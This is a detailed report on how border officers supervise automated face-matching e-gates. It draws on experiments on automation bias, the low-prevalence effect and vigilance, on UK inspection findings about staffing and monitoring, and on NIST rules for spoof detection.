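Experiments that compare a wrong verdict with no verdict give very different estimates of the harm. The table lists them in order. The figures for Fysh and Bindemann, Howard and colleagues, and Barragan and colleagues cover only mismatches labelled "same". The others combine both types of error. The row for Hua and colleagues uses the estimates above.

| Experiment | Correct with no verdict | Correct beside a wrong verdict | Relative fall |
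|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, ignoring labels | 63% | 61% | 3% |
| Howard and colleagues | 81% | 75% | 7% |
| Barragan and colleagues, uncovered faces | 86% | 79% | 8% |
| Carragher and colleagues, people who distrusted the system | 79% | 67% | 15% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, checking carefully | 69% | 48% | 30% |
| Carragher and colleagues, people who trusted the system | 78% | 53% | 32% |
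| Hua and colleagues | 45% | 27% | 40% |

The falls were smallest in experiments where the labels were worthless or people were trying to ignore them, and mostly larger where the machine was usually right and people knew it. An e-gate's matches are right far more often than any of these verdicts, so the lower half of the table is probably the better guide to what happens at a border. However, the experiments also differ in the faces they used and in many other ways.

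Suppose 1,000 people try to get through a gate with a spoof, and the gate passes 100 of them. A guard who doesn't see the machine's verdict catches half of all spoofs. Multiplying the two miss rates, 10% and 50%, suggests that 5%, or 50 people, will get past both checks. If seeing the machine's "match" cuts the guard's detection rate by 40%, the guard catches 30 of the 100 instead of 50, and 70 get through. If the cut is 7%, about 53 or 54 get through. The 40% and 7% cuts come from matching errors and might be larger or smaller for spoofs. The other numbers are invented.

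Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the checks are independent. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(gate misses) × P(guard misses, given that the gate has missed)

The last term is probably higher than the guard's ordinary miss rate, because the verdict influences the guard and the gate has already removed the crude spoofs. Suppose the guard, without seeing a verdict, would catch 50% of all spoofs but only 30% of the 100 that get past the gate. After the same 40% cut, the guard catches 18 and 82 get through.

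There is some evidence that people and algorithms find the same faces difficult to match. Carragher and Hancock compared the algorithm's similarity score for each pair of faces with the share of people who judged the pair correctly. The correlation was 0.56 for matches and −0.27 for mismatches, which are the pairs that matter with impostors. People did only slightly worse on the strangers whom the algorithm rated as more alike, and its ratings explained about 7% of the variation in accuracy between those pairs. People and algorithms often disagree about which strangers look alike, so a good officer could catch some impostors whom the machine readily accepts. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment had much more trouble with the pairs the algorithm got wrong, but the researchers had picked those pairs because they were close to the algorithm's threshold.

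A mask may give the officer more evidence that a face matcher does not use, such as waxy skin. Presentation attack detection (PAD) checks for some of the same signs as the officer, so PAD and the officer are more likely to miss the same masks.

### From the laboratory to the gate

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or a paid volunteer. Officers are unlikely to be much better at comparing faces, since experience helped passport officers and notaries little in earlier studies. They may differ more in how they respond to the machine. Long use of a reliable gate should increase their trust and make them more likely to accept its errors, as seemed to happen with the students who saw 140 pairs without a wrong label. But officers also know what a mistake could lead to, whereas volunteers lose nothing by accepting an impostor, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that this sense of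 responsibility might reduce the bias towards accepting a match.

The photos were mostly clear, and in most of the experiments people could study them for as long as they liked. The volunteers should therefore have relied less on the verdict than an officer who glances at a moving traveller on a screen. An officer with a direct view of the gates, though, has the advantage of seeing a live face from several angles.

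Participants also saw a mixture of verdicts, which regularly reminded them that the machine could return either one. A monitoring officer repeatedly sees people pass with a match, while the gate turns the others away. At the referrals desk, nearly everyone arrives after a rejection, and most are honest. Howard and colleagues suggest that officers could get into the habit of explaining such rejections away and overruling them. An officer might then let through an impostor whom the gate had correctly rejected, because so many of the rejections seen that day had been false.

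The largest difference from an e-gate is probably that every experiment required an answer for every pair of faces. Participants had to look at both faces, and the researchers measured whether they trusted their own judgement or the machine's verdict. At an e-gate, the traveller walks through unless the officer acts. An officer who would have rejected a wrong match in the laboratory may never compare the two faces, so the experiments are likely to overstate how many impostors a monitoring officer would catch.

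The verdict's effect on how officers judge spoofs is harder to predict. A "match" means only that the faces are alike, not that the traveller's face is real, so an officer who kept this distinction in mind could accept the match and still stop the traveller for wearing a mask. But the officer may take a green light and an opening door to mean that the traveller has passed every check. If the officer knows that the gate also runs PAD, the open door means that PAD raised no alarm, which is a much more direct reason than a match alone to accept an odd-looking face as natural.

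## Rare impostors and long watches

In many face-matching experiments, half of the pairs are mismatches. But at a border, nearly everyone is the rightful holder of their passport, so an officer may work for weeks without meeting an impostor. This rarity affects how much evidence the officer should require before stopping someone. Long watches also affect how well the officer keeps checking faces.

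### How rarity should change an officer's standard

Signal detection theory treats an officer's impression of a traveller as a point on a scale from "surely the same person as the photo" to "surely somebody else". Impostors tend to fall higher on the scale than honest travellers, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the two groups' averages is d′. The criterion (c) is the point above which the officer raises an alarm, measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

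In *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, Baker, Mondloch and colleagues report an average d′ of 1.73 for 249 people who took a shortened Glasgow Face Matching Test. Their average criterion was close to zero, so as a group they favoured neither "same person" nor "different people". An observer with that d′ and a criterion of exactly zero catches 81% of impostors and wrongly stops 19% of honest travellers. If the observer raises the criterion to 1 but is just as able to tell faces apart, they catch 45% of impostors and wrongly stop 3% of honest travellers.

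The best place for the criterion depends on how common impostors are and how bad each error is. Stopping a traveller makes sense when the odds that they are an impostor, multiplied by the cost of missing one, exceed the cost of a false alarm. As with masks, those odds depend on both prevalence and the strength of the visual evidence. If impressions of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the evidence at point c has a strength of e^(d′ × c), which gives

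best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[ (1 − p) ÷ p × F ÷ M ]

where p is the prevalence (the share of travellers who are impostors), F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. The table applies the formula to an observer with a d′ of 1.73.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Impostors caught | Honest travellers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0 | 81% | 19% |
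| 1 in 10 | 1 | 1.27 | 34% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 2.66 | 4% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5.32 | under 0.001% | almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.33 | 32% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 81% | 19% |

A rational observer therefore raises fewer alarms as impostors become rarer, and misses a larger share of them. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the share of impostors missed rises from 19% to 66% when impostors go from one in two travellers to one in ten. Yet the observer makes about 8 errors per 100 travellers, compared with 19 for somebody who kept the old criterion.

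Few people would consider a missed impostor and a false alarm equally bad at a border. In the earlier example, a missed impostor was equivalent to between ten and 1,000 hours of an officer's time and a false alarm to five minutes, so a miss was 120 to 12,000 times as bad. If one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, the best policy at the low end of that range is to stop almost nobody, and at the high end it is to stop about a fifth of honest travellers.

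People seem to adjust better to how rare impostors are than to how serious a miss would be. Baker and Bindemann (2025), in *Decision-Making Framing in Facial Image Comparison*, attribute this to a dislike of being wrong. Adjusting to rarity makes people right more often, whereas adjusting to the seriousness of a miss makes them wrong more often, because they must accept many more false alarms. An officer may therefore relax because impostors are rare, without staying suspicious enough given the harm one could do.

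### The disputed evidence on faces

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect, and much of the early research on it was about baggage screening. In one experiment, people searched simulated X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. They missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when 2% of the bags contained one than when 50% did.

Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, found a similar effect with faces. Volunteers judged more than 200 pairs, each with a recent photo and a student ID photo taken up to seven years earlier, according to Medical Xpress (2014). The miss rate was roughly twice as high when mismatches made up 10% of pairs as when they made up half, though later papers report slightly different figures. Mueller and colleagues say that people missed nearly 50% of mismatches in the first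 case and 25% in the second, while *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* gives 45% and 20%.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the effect, which persisted when Papesh and Goldinger let people reconsider their first answers and when they told people to avoid errors by deliberating carefully. A shift in the criterion is a better explanation, and the shift may have been sensible. People had to wait after a mistake, apparently for two seconds if they had rejected a match and four if they had accepted a mismatch. Someone with a d′ of 1.73 who wanted to minimize this waiting would miss about 10% of mismatches at 50% prevalence and 50% at 10% prevalence. The second figure is very close to the actual miss rate, though people's real d′ may have been different.

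Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell (2010), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, had found no such effect. Their observers detected mismatches equally well whether these made up 2% or 50% of pairs. The result held when people could sort the faces as cards and look at each one repeatedly, and when the experimenters limited viewing time. Bindemann and colleagues concluded that rarity does not impair passport checks. At 2% prevalence, however, a series of 200 pairs contains only four mismatches, so each person's detection rate is a very rough measure.

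Baker and Bindemann's 2025 study is harder to classify. They told 208 people to expect mismatches in either 50% or 20% of the pairs, gave them no feedback and compared the groups on 40 pairs that everyone saw, half of them mismatches. Overall accuracy and d′ were about the same in both groups, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* counts this among studies that found no significant difference in performance. But the group that expected few mismatches answered "same" far more readily. With equal sensitivity, people who answer "same" more often must accept more impostors, and their overall accuracy holds up only because they also accept more rightful holders. For a border agency that cares mainly about impostors, this result supports Papesh and Goldinger.

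The same study tested whether the wording of the answers matters. Some participants chose between "same" and "different", and others between "same" and "proceed to next trial". The wording made no measurable difference in any of the three experiments, so relabelling an officer's buttons would probably not offset the expectation that travellers are honest.

### Whether feedback explains the disagreement

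One proposed explanation is that rarity makes people miss more targets only if they are told after each answer whether they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested this by asking people whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue. Blue dots made up half of the first 200 and then, without warning, a tenth of the next 400. Once blue had become rare, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue if they received feedback and more of them blue if they did not. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, although people who had already done the task with feedback did not show the reverse shift when the feedback stopped.

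Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and may compensate by saying it more. People with feedback discover that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious. This explanation could reconcile the face studies, since participants in Papesh and Goldinger's study learned of every mistake through a delay. It would account for the 2010 result if the observers could not learn how rare the mismatches were.

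Experiments with faces support part of this explanation. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, found that feedback made the low-prevalence effect worse. The effect was also larger when the two photos of a person were taken further apart. With photos taken on the same day, 91 students became more willing to accept a mismatch when only 20% of pairs were mismatches, but their d′ did not change. With photos taken at least a year apart, willingness to accept a mismatch rose and d′ fell. Passport photos can be ten years old, so the effect at a border could be larger.

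Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Baker and Bindemann's participants shifted their criterion without any, after simply being told the rate. Baker and Bindemann also cite experiments in which people leaned towards "match" when the task took place in a virtual airport, or when one of the photos appeared inside an identity document. These people may have assumed that most document holders are honest. People's leaning towards "match" seems to depend on whether they believe impostors are rare, and feedback is one of several things that can lead them to believe it.

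Officers have strong reasons to believe it. They know from experience that nearly all travellers are honest. Missed impostors are rarely discovered, so most of the mistakes officers hear about are false alarms. An officer who learned only from these mistakes would raise fewer and fewer alarms.

### Security professionals

Professionals might resist the effect because they know what is at stake. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) tested this in three experiments in *When experience does not promote expertise*. In the two larger experiments, 704 and 1,462 participants watched a video of a person turning their head, shown next to a passport photo taken between six months and five years before or after the video. Each participant judged 100 pairs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatches. Some participants worked in bars, and others were police officers, guards or other security staff.

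The professionals were as susceptible to the low-prevalence effect as everyone else, and feedback did not eliminate it. Most of the effect came from a shift in the criterion, but d′ was also somewhat lower when mismatches were rare than when they made up half of the pairs. Neither years of experience nor days of training predicted how many mismatches people accepted. The largest experiment included only 17 border patrol officers and 21 airport security workers, too few to say much about either job.

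One questionnaire item did predict errors, which was whether professionals used digital aids to check identity at work. Those who used them accepted about 12 percentage points more of the mismatches than those who did not (95% confidence interval 5 to 19 points). The test offered no such aids. People who rely on machines may get less practice at comparing faces, as Bainbridge's argument about lost skills would predict. But only about 60 people reported using aids, and they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The aids also varied, from tools for checking watermarks to software that compares faces with police photos.

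The professionals did not seem to bring their everyday expectations into the test. If they had, they would probably have accepted more mismatches than the public at every prevalence. Weatherford and colleagues suggest the professionals treated the test as separate from their work. If so, an officer who does well on a test in which half the faces are mismatches may apply a much laxer standard at the gates. The Sydney passport officers' 14% miss rate came from a test of this kind.

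### A year at the gates

The following calculation assumes that one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, because nobody has measured the true rate. Fysh (2017), in *Time Pressure and Human-Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cites a parliamentary figure of 1,013 travellers whom the UK Border Force caught with fraudulently obtained genuine passports between 2015 and 2016. It is hard to estimate from this count how many others got through.

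Suppose also that a guard spends 1,000 hours a year watching gates that let through an average of 500 people an hour. The guard sees 500,000 travellers, of whom 50 are impostors, or one for every 20 hours of watching. If the guard wrongly suspects 1% of honest travellers, that makes about 5,000 false alarms a year, or five an hour. The number of false alarms for each true one is

(1 − p) × false-alarm rate ÷ (p × hit rate)

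Even a guard who caught every impostor would raise 100 false alarms for each correct one. The gate makes the ratio worse because it turns away some impostors before the guard judges them. If it stops nine out of ten, only five get through in a year. The table shows both cases, with hit rates from the simple signal detection calculation used earlier.

| Guard | Caught, if 50 impostors reach the guard | False alarms per capture | Caught, if 5 reach the guard | False alarms per capture |
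|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every impostor | 50 | 100 | 5 | 1,000 |
| d′ of 2.6 (Sydney officers) | 30 | 160 | 3 | 1,600 |
| d′ of 1.73 (Glasgow test average) | 14 | 360 | 1.4 | 3,600 |

A guard in the bottom row, working behind a gate that stops nine impostors in ten, would catch one or two impostors a year and raise about 3,600 false alarms for each one caught. Few people would keep acting on their suspicions if they were wrong that often. At five minutes a stop, the false alarms would also take more than 400 hours of staff time a year.

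Improving the gate makes the whole checkpoint safer, but because fewer impostors get past it, each of the guard's suspicions is less likely to be right. By the formula for the best criterion, the guard should then require stronger evidence before stopping anyone, and will miss a larger share of the impostors who remain.

### Time on watch

Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, began with the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, radar operators missed signals on long watches, and Mackworth designed a laboratory task to find out why. In the clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial for two hours and responded whenever it made a double jump. They missed more double jumps after the first half-hour. The jumps were easy to recognise, so the hard part was continuing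 to watch for them. An officer at quiet gates has a similar task, except that an impostor is much harder to recognise.

Accuracy also declines when people compare faces for a long time, even if they must answer for every pair. Fysh reports that in studies by Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2013 and 2015), accuracy on pairs showing different people fell to around 50%. In the 2015 study, accuracy fell even when people were made to rest or moved to another desk.

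Fysh's own experiments used more realistic pairs, with photos taken months apart. Accuracy on mismatches fell steadily within each session because people became more inclined to answer "match". If this shift in criterion was the main change, it would help explain why rest did not improve accuracy in the 2015 study, since a rested person may still expect the next pair to match. But the longer version of Fysh's test contains few mismatches, so some of the drift may have come from people learning that mismatches were rare. Tiredness and the low-prevalence effect are hard to separate in such a test, and they would occur together at a border.

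In experiments that Fysh and Bindemann published in 2017, people matched faces less accurately under time pressure, and they became more likely to answer "match" as the sessions went on. They had no algorithm to help them, whereas participants in Hua and colleagues' study could make up for a short look by following the algorithm's answer.

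## What officers at working e-gates do

An officer at an e-gate may have to deal with an alert, a gate that has just broken down and a queue running out of the hall, whereas volunteers in an experiment have one job. The most detailed public accounts of this work come from Britain's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), whose staff watch officers at ports, interview them and read their rosters. *An Inspection of Border Force Operations at Stansted Airport* (Bolt, 2018) drew on six days at the airport in November 2017. *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022) relied almost entirely on documents and video calls because of the pandemic. For Neal's re-inspection in May 2023, inspectors spent one day at each of Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted.

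### Thirty images and ten seconds

At Stansted in 2017, the monitoring screens showed three images for each gate: the passport page on the reader, the photo from the chip and the camera's view of the traveller. An officer supervising ten gates had 30 images on two screens. According to Bolt, a gate typically opened less than ten seconds after a traveller's details appeared. When all ten gates were busy, the officer had about one second for each person.

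Officers told the inspectors that they could manage ten gates because new software decided whether to admit each traveller, so they rarely had to do anything. That is a good reason to think they could deal with exceptions, but a poor reason to think they could catch the software's mistakes.

Senior managers at Stansted said that moving from five gates per officer to ten would free the equivalent of 56 shifts a week. The figure is plausible, because thirty gates would then need three officers at a time instead of six, and staffing three posts around the clock takes about 63 eight-hour shifts a week.

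Staff said their main tasks were stopping two people from entering a gate together and catching attempts to fool the camera, for example with a photograph. The later inspection's list of principal tasks does not include catching such attempts. A photograph is a crude spoof, and the mask experiments suggest that people who expect crude fakes may overlook realistic ones.

Neal found that officers got about an hour of informal, on-the-job training for the monitoring role, and that there was no standard course. The experienced officers who taught them had learned from the suppliers when the gates were first installed several years earlier, and had received no refresher since.

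Faults take up much of a monitoring officer's attention. During two hours at Stansted in 2023, inspectors saw four outages, the longest of which stopped five gates for about 15 minutes. Monitoring officers had to log the faults and try to restart the system. In the earlier inspection, officers complained that they could spend ten minutes or more on hold when they phoned the Home Office's IT desk to report a fault.

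One officer in that inspection estimated that the gates were out of action about 30% of the time, while central records regularly showed availability above 99%. The officer was probably exaggerating, but even 1% downtime means a lot of interruptions for someone looking after many gates. If 30 gates run for 18 hours a day and each is down 1% of the time, they lose more than five gate-hours a day.

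Stansted's monitoring officers received alerts on slips of paper when intelligence about a passenger arrived too late for staff to enter it into the computer system. They then had to look for the passenger's name among ten gates in the few seconds before each door opened.

### How long a watch lasts

Home Office procedures recommend that an officer monitor the gates for no more than 30 minutes of continuous passenger processing, and set a maximum of one hour. Frontex's guidelines, as Neal quotes them, also recommend 30 minutes at most. They suggest that the operator and the staff who assist travellers swap tasks every 20 to 30 minutes, but allow longer spells if passenger flow is moderate or there are natural pauses between flights. The 30-minute limit fits Mackworth's finding that people missed more signals after the first half-hour.

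Officers interviewed in 2020 and 2021 said that their ports rarely kept to these times, and spells of two or three hours were not uncommon. One officer found it "difficult to concentrate after 2 hours". Another said that three or four hours was fine and "I still feel effective", but had no way of knowing whether this was true.

The inspectors recommended that managers enforce the one-hour limit. The Home Office accepted this in its *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022), said that it had already reissued the instructions and promised to monitor compliance. By May 2023 the department considered the matter closed, but that month officers at all three airports told inspectors that they regularly exceeded the limit.

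At Stansted, inspectors saw monitoring officers work for 1 hour and 45 minutes, and officers said they were rostered on the gates for an average of 90 minutes. At Luton, one officer said they had been at the screen for almost two hours, and past rosters showed that spells of more than an hour were common. Frontex's allowance for quiet periods doesn't apply to Stansted, where inspectors saw all 30 gates open and a queue too long for its space.

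When ten gates are admitting 2,400 travellers an hour, their maximum in the earlier examples, an officer sees about 1,200 people in 30 minutes and 4,200 in an hour and three-quarters. The inspectors didn't test whether officers noticed less towards the end of these long watches, so any decline is an inference from vigilance research.

Rosters explain part of the problem. At Luton, the officer due to take over was often diverted to other work because the airport was busy. Shorter watches also require more handovers. Three monitoring posts need six an hour if officers change every 30 minutes, but two if they change every 90. The Home Office (2024) accepted the one-hour limit for a second time and set a target date of 31 March 2024. It added that local managers would act "bearing in mind the need to maintain business delivery", which leaves room for them to keep diverting relief officers when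 an airport is busy.

### The officers around the gates

Frontex separates the operator, who supervises the gates, from the border guards who handle exceptions and redirect travellers. It also describes customer service staff, employed by the port, who show people how to use the gates. Dividing the work this way lets each officer concentrate, as long as every role has enough people and they can contact one another. The table gives Neal's findings from 2023.

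| | Heathrow Terminal 4 | Luton | Stansted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring officers' direct view | Gates and queue | 10 of 15 gates | Gates |
| Monitoring officers' radios | None | One each | One between three |
| Roving officers on duty | One | One | One, with up to 30 gates open |
| Longest spell at the screen | Over an hour, by officers' accounts | Almost two hours, by one officer's account | 1 hour 45 minutes, seen by inspectors |
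| Face-matching equipment at referral desks | Not seen in use | Not seen in use | Not seen in use |

Luton's monitoring desks stood behind the gates and to one side. Five gates were at a right angle to the rest, so the officer could not see them from the desk and could monitor them only on the screen.

Roving officers were often too busy with other work to study faces. At Luton, they opened barriers for aircrew and passengers who needed assistance, explained how the gates worked and redirected people who couldn't use them. Border Force had put up a podium there to remind officers of their safeguarding duties, but it stood at a narrow point in the queue, where crowds often surrounded the officers. At Heathrow, one roving officer stood still for 20 minutes without speaking to a passenger, and thought spotting unaccompanied children was the monitoring officer's job.

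The Home Office replied that officers find it extremely difficult to avoid such requests with so many passengers, and that they are right to help. But while an officer explains where to put a passport, other people walk past unobserved.

Airport staff do some of this work. At the end of August 2020, Heathrow withdrew the hosts who guided passengers to its gates. Officers told Neal's inspectors that roving officers then had to manage the queue, so they might miss things. Several passengers entered gates carrying babies, which the rules forbid. Border Force officers stopped them each time, but in September the agency closed the gates at Terminal 2 for two days, until the airport supplied more staff.

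Border Force guidance recommends at least two roving officers where there are more than ten gates. Neal concluded that none of the three airports followed it. The criticism is fair for Luton and Stansted but less certain for Heathrow Terminal 4, which had exactly ten gates in 2021. Border Force told Bolt in 2018 that Stansted always had two roving officers when all 30 gates were open, but in 2023 inspectors saw 30 gates open there with one, and managers admitted that sometimes nobody was in the role.

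More than half of the roving officers inspectors saw at Heathrow and Luton were seasonal staff, who have less training than permanent officers. They are not necessarily worse at noticing people. Stansted's seasonal workers in 2017 included retired police officers, and Bolt thought their experience of talking to the public made Border Force more effective.

An officer with a suspicion must also be able to pass it on before the traveller leaves. At Heathrow, staff shouted and waved to each other across the hall. A referrals officer, who had neither a radio nor a telephone, had to leave the desk to deal with a passenger who had triggered an alert. The monitoring officer called the duty manager's office on a mobile phone, and a manager arrived eight minutes later. That passenger was already at a desk. A monitoring officer using the same method would be unlikely to stop someone who was walking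 towards the baggage hall.

Referrals officers at Luton may have been better equipped, but the evidence is inconsistent. One chapter of Neal's re-inspection says that referrals officers at all three airports lacked radios, while another says that Luton's officers had them and could reach their colleagues immediately. The Home Office partially accepted the recommendation to give every officer at the gates a radio. It promised a review and said that what each port received would depend on its needs.

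In the 2020 and 2021 interviews, referrals officers said they regularly used the face-matching device at their desk and trusted it. Two years later, inspectors saw no one use it at any of the three airports, although under the procedures, officers should actively consider using it.

The inspectors were surprised by how little officers used the device, even after considering that many rejected passengers may not have needed a face comparison. At Stansted, the gates turned away many EU passengers, most of them because they had once applied unsuccessfully for settled status, the right of EU citizens to stay in Britain after it left the union. Some had since succeeded, but the old entries were still on Home Office systems. Referrals officers can see a code that explains each rejection, and comparing faces adds little if the gate has already matched the face.

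The stale records probably still do some harm because they add to the number of needless rejections. Howard and colleagues warned that such rejections could teach officers to explain away the machine's alerts.

### What officers caught

Inspectors met many capable officers. The four monitoring officers they watched, two at Luton and two at Heathrow, explained their responsibilities clearly. One roving officer had chosen a position that every passenger had to pass, and could list the signs that would make them intervene. Another picked up the passport of a traveller who was eligible to use the gates, saw that pages were missing and sent the traveller to a forgery specialist. A gate would not have detected the missing pages, because it reads only the photo page and the chip.

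At Stansted, a monitoring officer left the desk, against advice, to stop a passenger at the jammed exit doors, then asked a colleague whether the system had properly cleared the last person to use that gate. It had, and the passenger went on their way. Inspectors praised the quick response. But the fault was an open door, the kind of obvious failure Bainbridge wanted designers to aim for, and the incident involved no impostor and did not require the officer to judge a face.

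A case that Bolt's inspectors saw in 2017 is more informative, because the gate accepted the wrong person. A woman entered the country on her cousin's passport, apparently by mistake. Her cousin then tried to follow on the woman's passport, and two gates rejected her. When the woman came back to hand over the right passport, the monitoring officer noticed what was happening, left the screens and intercepted them. Both women had to go to a staffed desk.

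The first woman was an accidental impostor. The inspectors called this an unintentional "spoofing", although nobody wore a disguise or showed the camera a picture. The gates could accept one cousin and refuse the other because they were making different comparisons. The first woman's live face resembled her cousin's photo closely enough to reach the threshold. The second comparison was between the cousin's live face and a different photo, perhaps older or less clear, so the score could easily be lower.

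The officer did well to notice a passenger walking back towards the gates. But nobody had stopped the first woman while she was inside the gate, when the screen should have shown her live picture and her cousin's chip photo together. She was caught because she came back. The cousin's rejection would probably have exposed the swap eventually, since she would have arrived at the referrals desk with somebody else's passport. A deliberate impostor travelling alone would have no reason to walk back and no companion holding the wrong passport.

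Mistakes like this are useful evidence because the people who make them have no reason to hide. Officers in the 2020 and 2021 interviews also recalled very rare cases of someone getting through on a relative's passport. Relatives tend to look more alike than strangers, so a record of every such swap, including those the gates rejected, would show how well the system tells similar-looking people apart.

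### The impostors nobody counted

The Home Office counts "control breaches", in which a gate lets a passenger through in error. It gave Neal's inspectors records of 60 since 2018. Gate failures caused most of them, and passengers, officers or airport hosts caused the rest. The inspectors concluded that breaches are very rare, but the records include only breaches that somebody noticed. If both the gate and the officer accept an impostor, the crossing is recorded as successful.

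The same difficulty arose during the pandemic, when staff reported that some passengers had gone through the gates in surgical masks. A Home Office official was reassured that every recorded case involved the genuine passport holder. The inspectors asked whether others had got through unnoticed. Honest travellers have no reason to slip away afterwards, so they may well be over-represented among the recorded cases.

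Watching for longer would not have solved this. If, as before, one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor and the gates stop nine out of ten impostors, inspectors would have to watch about a million crossings, or 2,000 hours at 500 crossings an hour, for ten impostors to get past the machine. They would still need a way to identify those ten. The agency can measure how many impostors the officers miss only by sending people through on purpose as a test, and Frontex added a recommendation for such "white-hat" testing of automated border systems in 2015.

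The inspectors reported mostly on queues, staffing and the protection of children, and did not record how often a monitoring officer looked at a traveller's face or compared it with the photo. Their findings provide good evidence about whether officers were in a position to catch an impostor, but almost no evidence about how many they caught. Officers knew that the inspectors were there and were probably more careful than usual, so the lapses may be more common on ordinary days. But a single day at an airport can also be unusually bad, which would make the lapses seem more common than they are.

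Data on the gates' own errors are just as scarce. The Home Office gave Neal no document showing how often the gates then in use accepted impostors. It did give him a forecast for their replacement, a false accept rate of "around 0.01% (1 in 100,000 imposter attempts)". The two figures are inconsistent, since 0.01% is one in 10,000. If the percentage is right, ten times as many impostors would get past the gate as the ratio implies, and only the officer could still stop them.

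Until 2021, local managers received a breakdown of rejections that included failed face checks. A new computer system then gave them little more than totals, although the Home Office says it has since introduced more detailed reports. The public gets even less information. In July 2023 Britain's information regulator, the ICO (2023), upheld the Home Office's refusal to release information about the e-gates at Heathrow, ruling that disclosure could harm law enforcement. Secrecy may keep details of a gate's weaknesses from people who want to exploit them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officers make up for those weaknesses.

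No later inspection appears to have examined the monitoring desk. The ICIBI's plan for 2026–27 lists the inspections it had completed or begun, and none has e-gates in its title. One, on the benefits of the Home Office's programme for a new border and immigration system, may touch on the gates.

### Fewer stops at the border

Newer systems give officers fewer chances to see a traveller properly. Vision-Box, which supplies Britain's gates, has worked on a scheme at Dubai airport in which passengers register their faces at check-in and then go through security and boarding on a face scan alone, as Neal describes. Britain's passport-free gates follow the same principle, so a monitoring screen like Stansted's would have no passport page to show.

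The number of travellers per officer could rise steeply. If a crossing took five seconds instead of 15, ten gates would admit two people every second, or 7,200 an hour. In a corridor without doors, people would also be walking, perhaps side by side, and an officer who doubted a match could not simply keep a door shut. The officer would get a shorter look at a moving face, and people are likely to rely most on the machine in those conditions.

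Such a corridor would also give officers more time to check faces, since they wouldn't have to deal with jammed doors or prevent tailgating. Whether they used it that way would depend on their managers. When software took over the routine decisions at Stansted in 2017, managers gave each officer twice as many gates.

The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, adds a registration step to border checks. It records a facial image of most non-EU visitors on short stays and, for many, their fingerprints. The first registration gives border guards a reason to examine a traveller carefully, and later checks can use a picture taken at the border rather than one the traveller supplied to a passport office. That would help against morphs. But registration takes time, which leaves guards with growing queues less time to examine each face. If an impostor passes the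 first check, the new record will contain the impostor's own face.

British officers worry about losing contact with travellers. *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (Tuckett, 2026) drew on a survey of 520 staff and visits to ports between September 2025 and February 2026. Officers and managers told inspectors that an automated border would be less secure and would mean fewer questions about why people were coming. Many frontline staff also suspected that the real aim was to cut jobs. These are opinions, not measurements, and the staff have an obvious interest in the matter.

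The figures on refusals give it some support. In 2025 Britain refused entry to 18,279 people who then left, about one in 3,200 non-British arrivals. In 53% of cases with a recorded reason, the officer was not satisfied that the person was a genuine visitor. Officers usually reach that conclusion by asking questions, which a gate doesn't do. But the figures contain little information about impostors, and Tuckett found the underlying data poor.

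Much of the checking is due to move to before people travel, when officials can consult databases and intelligence. This could stop many unwanted visitors, but it can't show who is standing in front of the camera at the border. Tuckett found limited evidence that the Home Office had considered whether the new border would still need officers to deal with travellers face to face, and recommended that Border Force settle this before redesigning officers' work.

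## What standards and laws expect of the human supervisor

British inspectors judged officers against the Home Office's procedures and Frontex's guidelines. Several other texts also set duties for people who supervise face verification, but they differ on how well such a person protects a system from spoofs. The differences show in whether they count a nearby person as a defence against spoofs, whether they still require PAD when somebody is there, and whether they call for that person to be tested.

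### Whether a person can replace PAD

The most detailed duties come from the US standards agency NIST. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A-4; Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) set out how organisations should check who somebody is before giving them an online account. The guidelines aren't about borders, but the staff they cover, like border guards, compare a live face with an identity document.

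Under NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the chapter with the detailed rules, the need for PAD depends on where the applicant is.

| Type of check | PAD | What staff must do about fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, nobody watching | Required | Nothing during the check, though NIST recommends manual reviews to catch errors in automated image analysis |
| Remote, with an agent on video | Required | Look for signs of manipulated video and ask the applicant to make random movements |
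| On site, with an operator | Not covered by the PAD rule | Look at the face for "unexpected non-natural materials" |

Presentation attack detection (PAD) must accept fewer than 7% of impostors' spoof attempts. This requirement applies even when an agent is on video, partly because someone could also feed altered video into the connection during a remote check. On site, the operator's inspection replaces the PAD requirement. NIST also reserves its highest level of assurance for attended on-site checks.

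It is doubtful that an operator detects spoofs as well as the PAD that NIST requires elsewhere. Even after a briefing, 10% of the museum visitors missed the mask in front of them, and students missed 20% of the masks in photos. The comparison is rough, because the spoofs in a PAD test may be easier or harder to detect than those masks. NIST's operator at least has to inspect every applicant's face, which an officer with ten busy gates cannot do. A monitoring officer is on site but often sees travellers much as the agent on video does, without being able to ask them to turn their heads.

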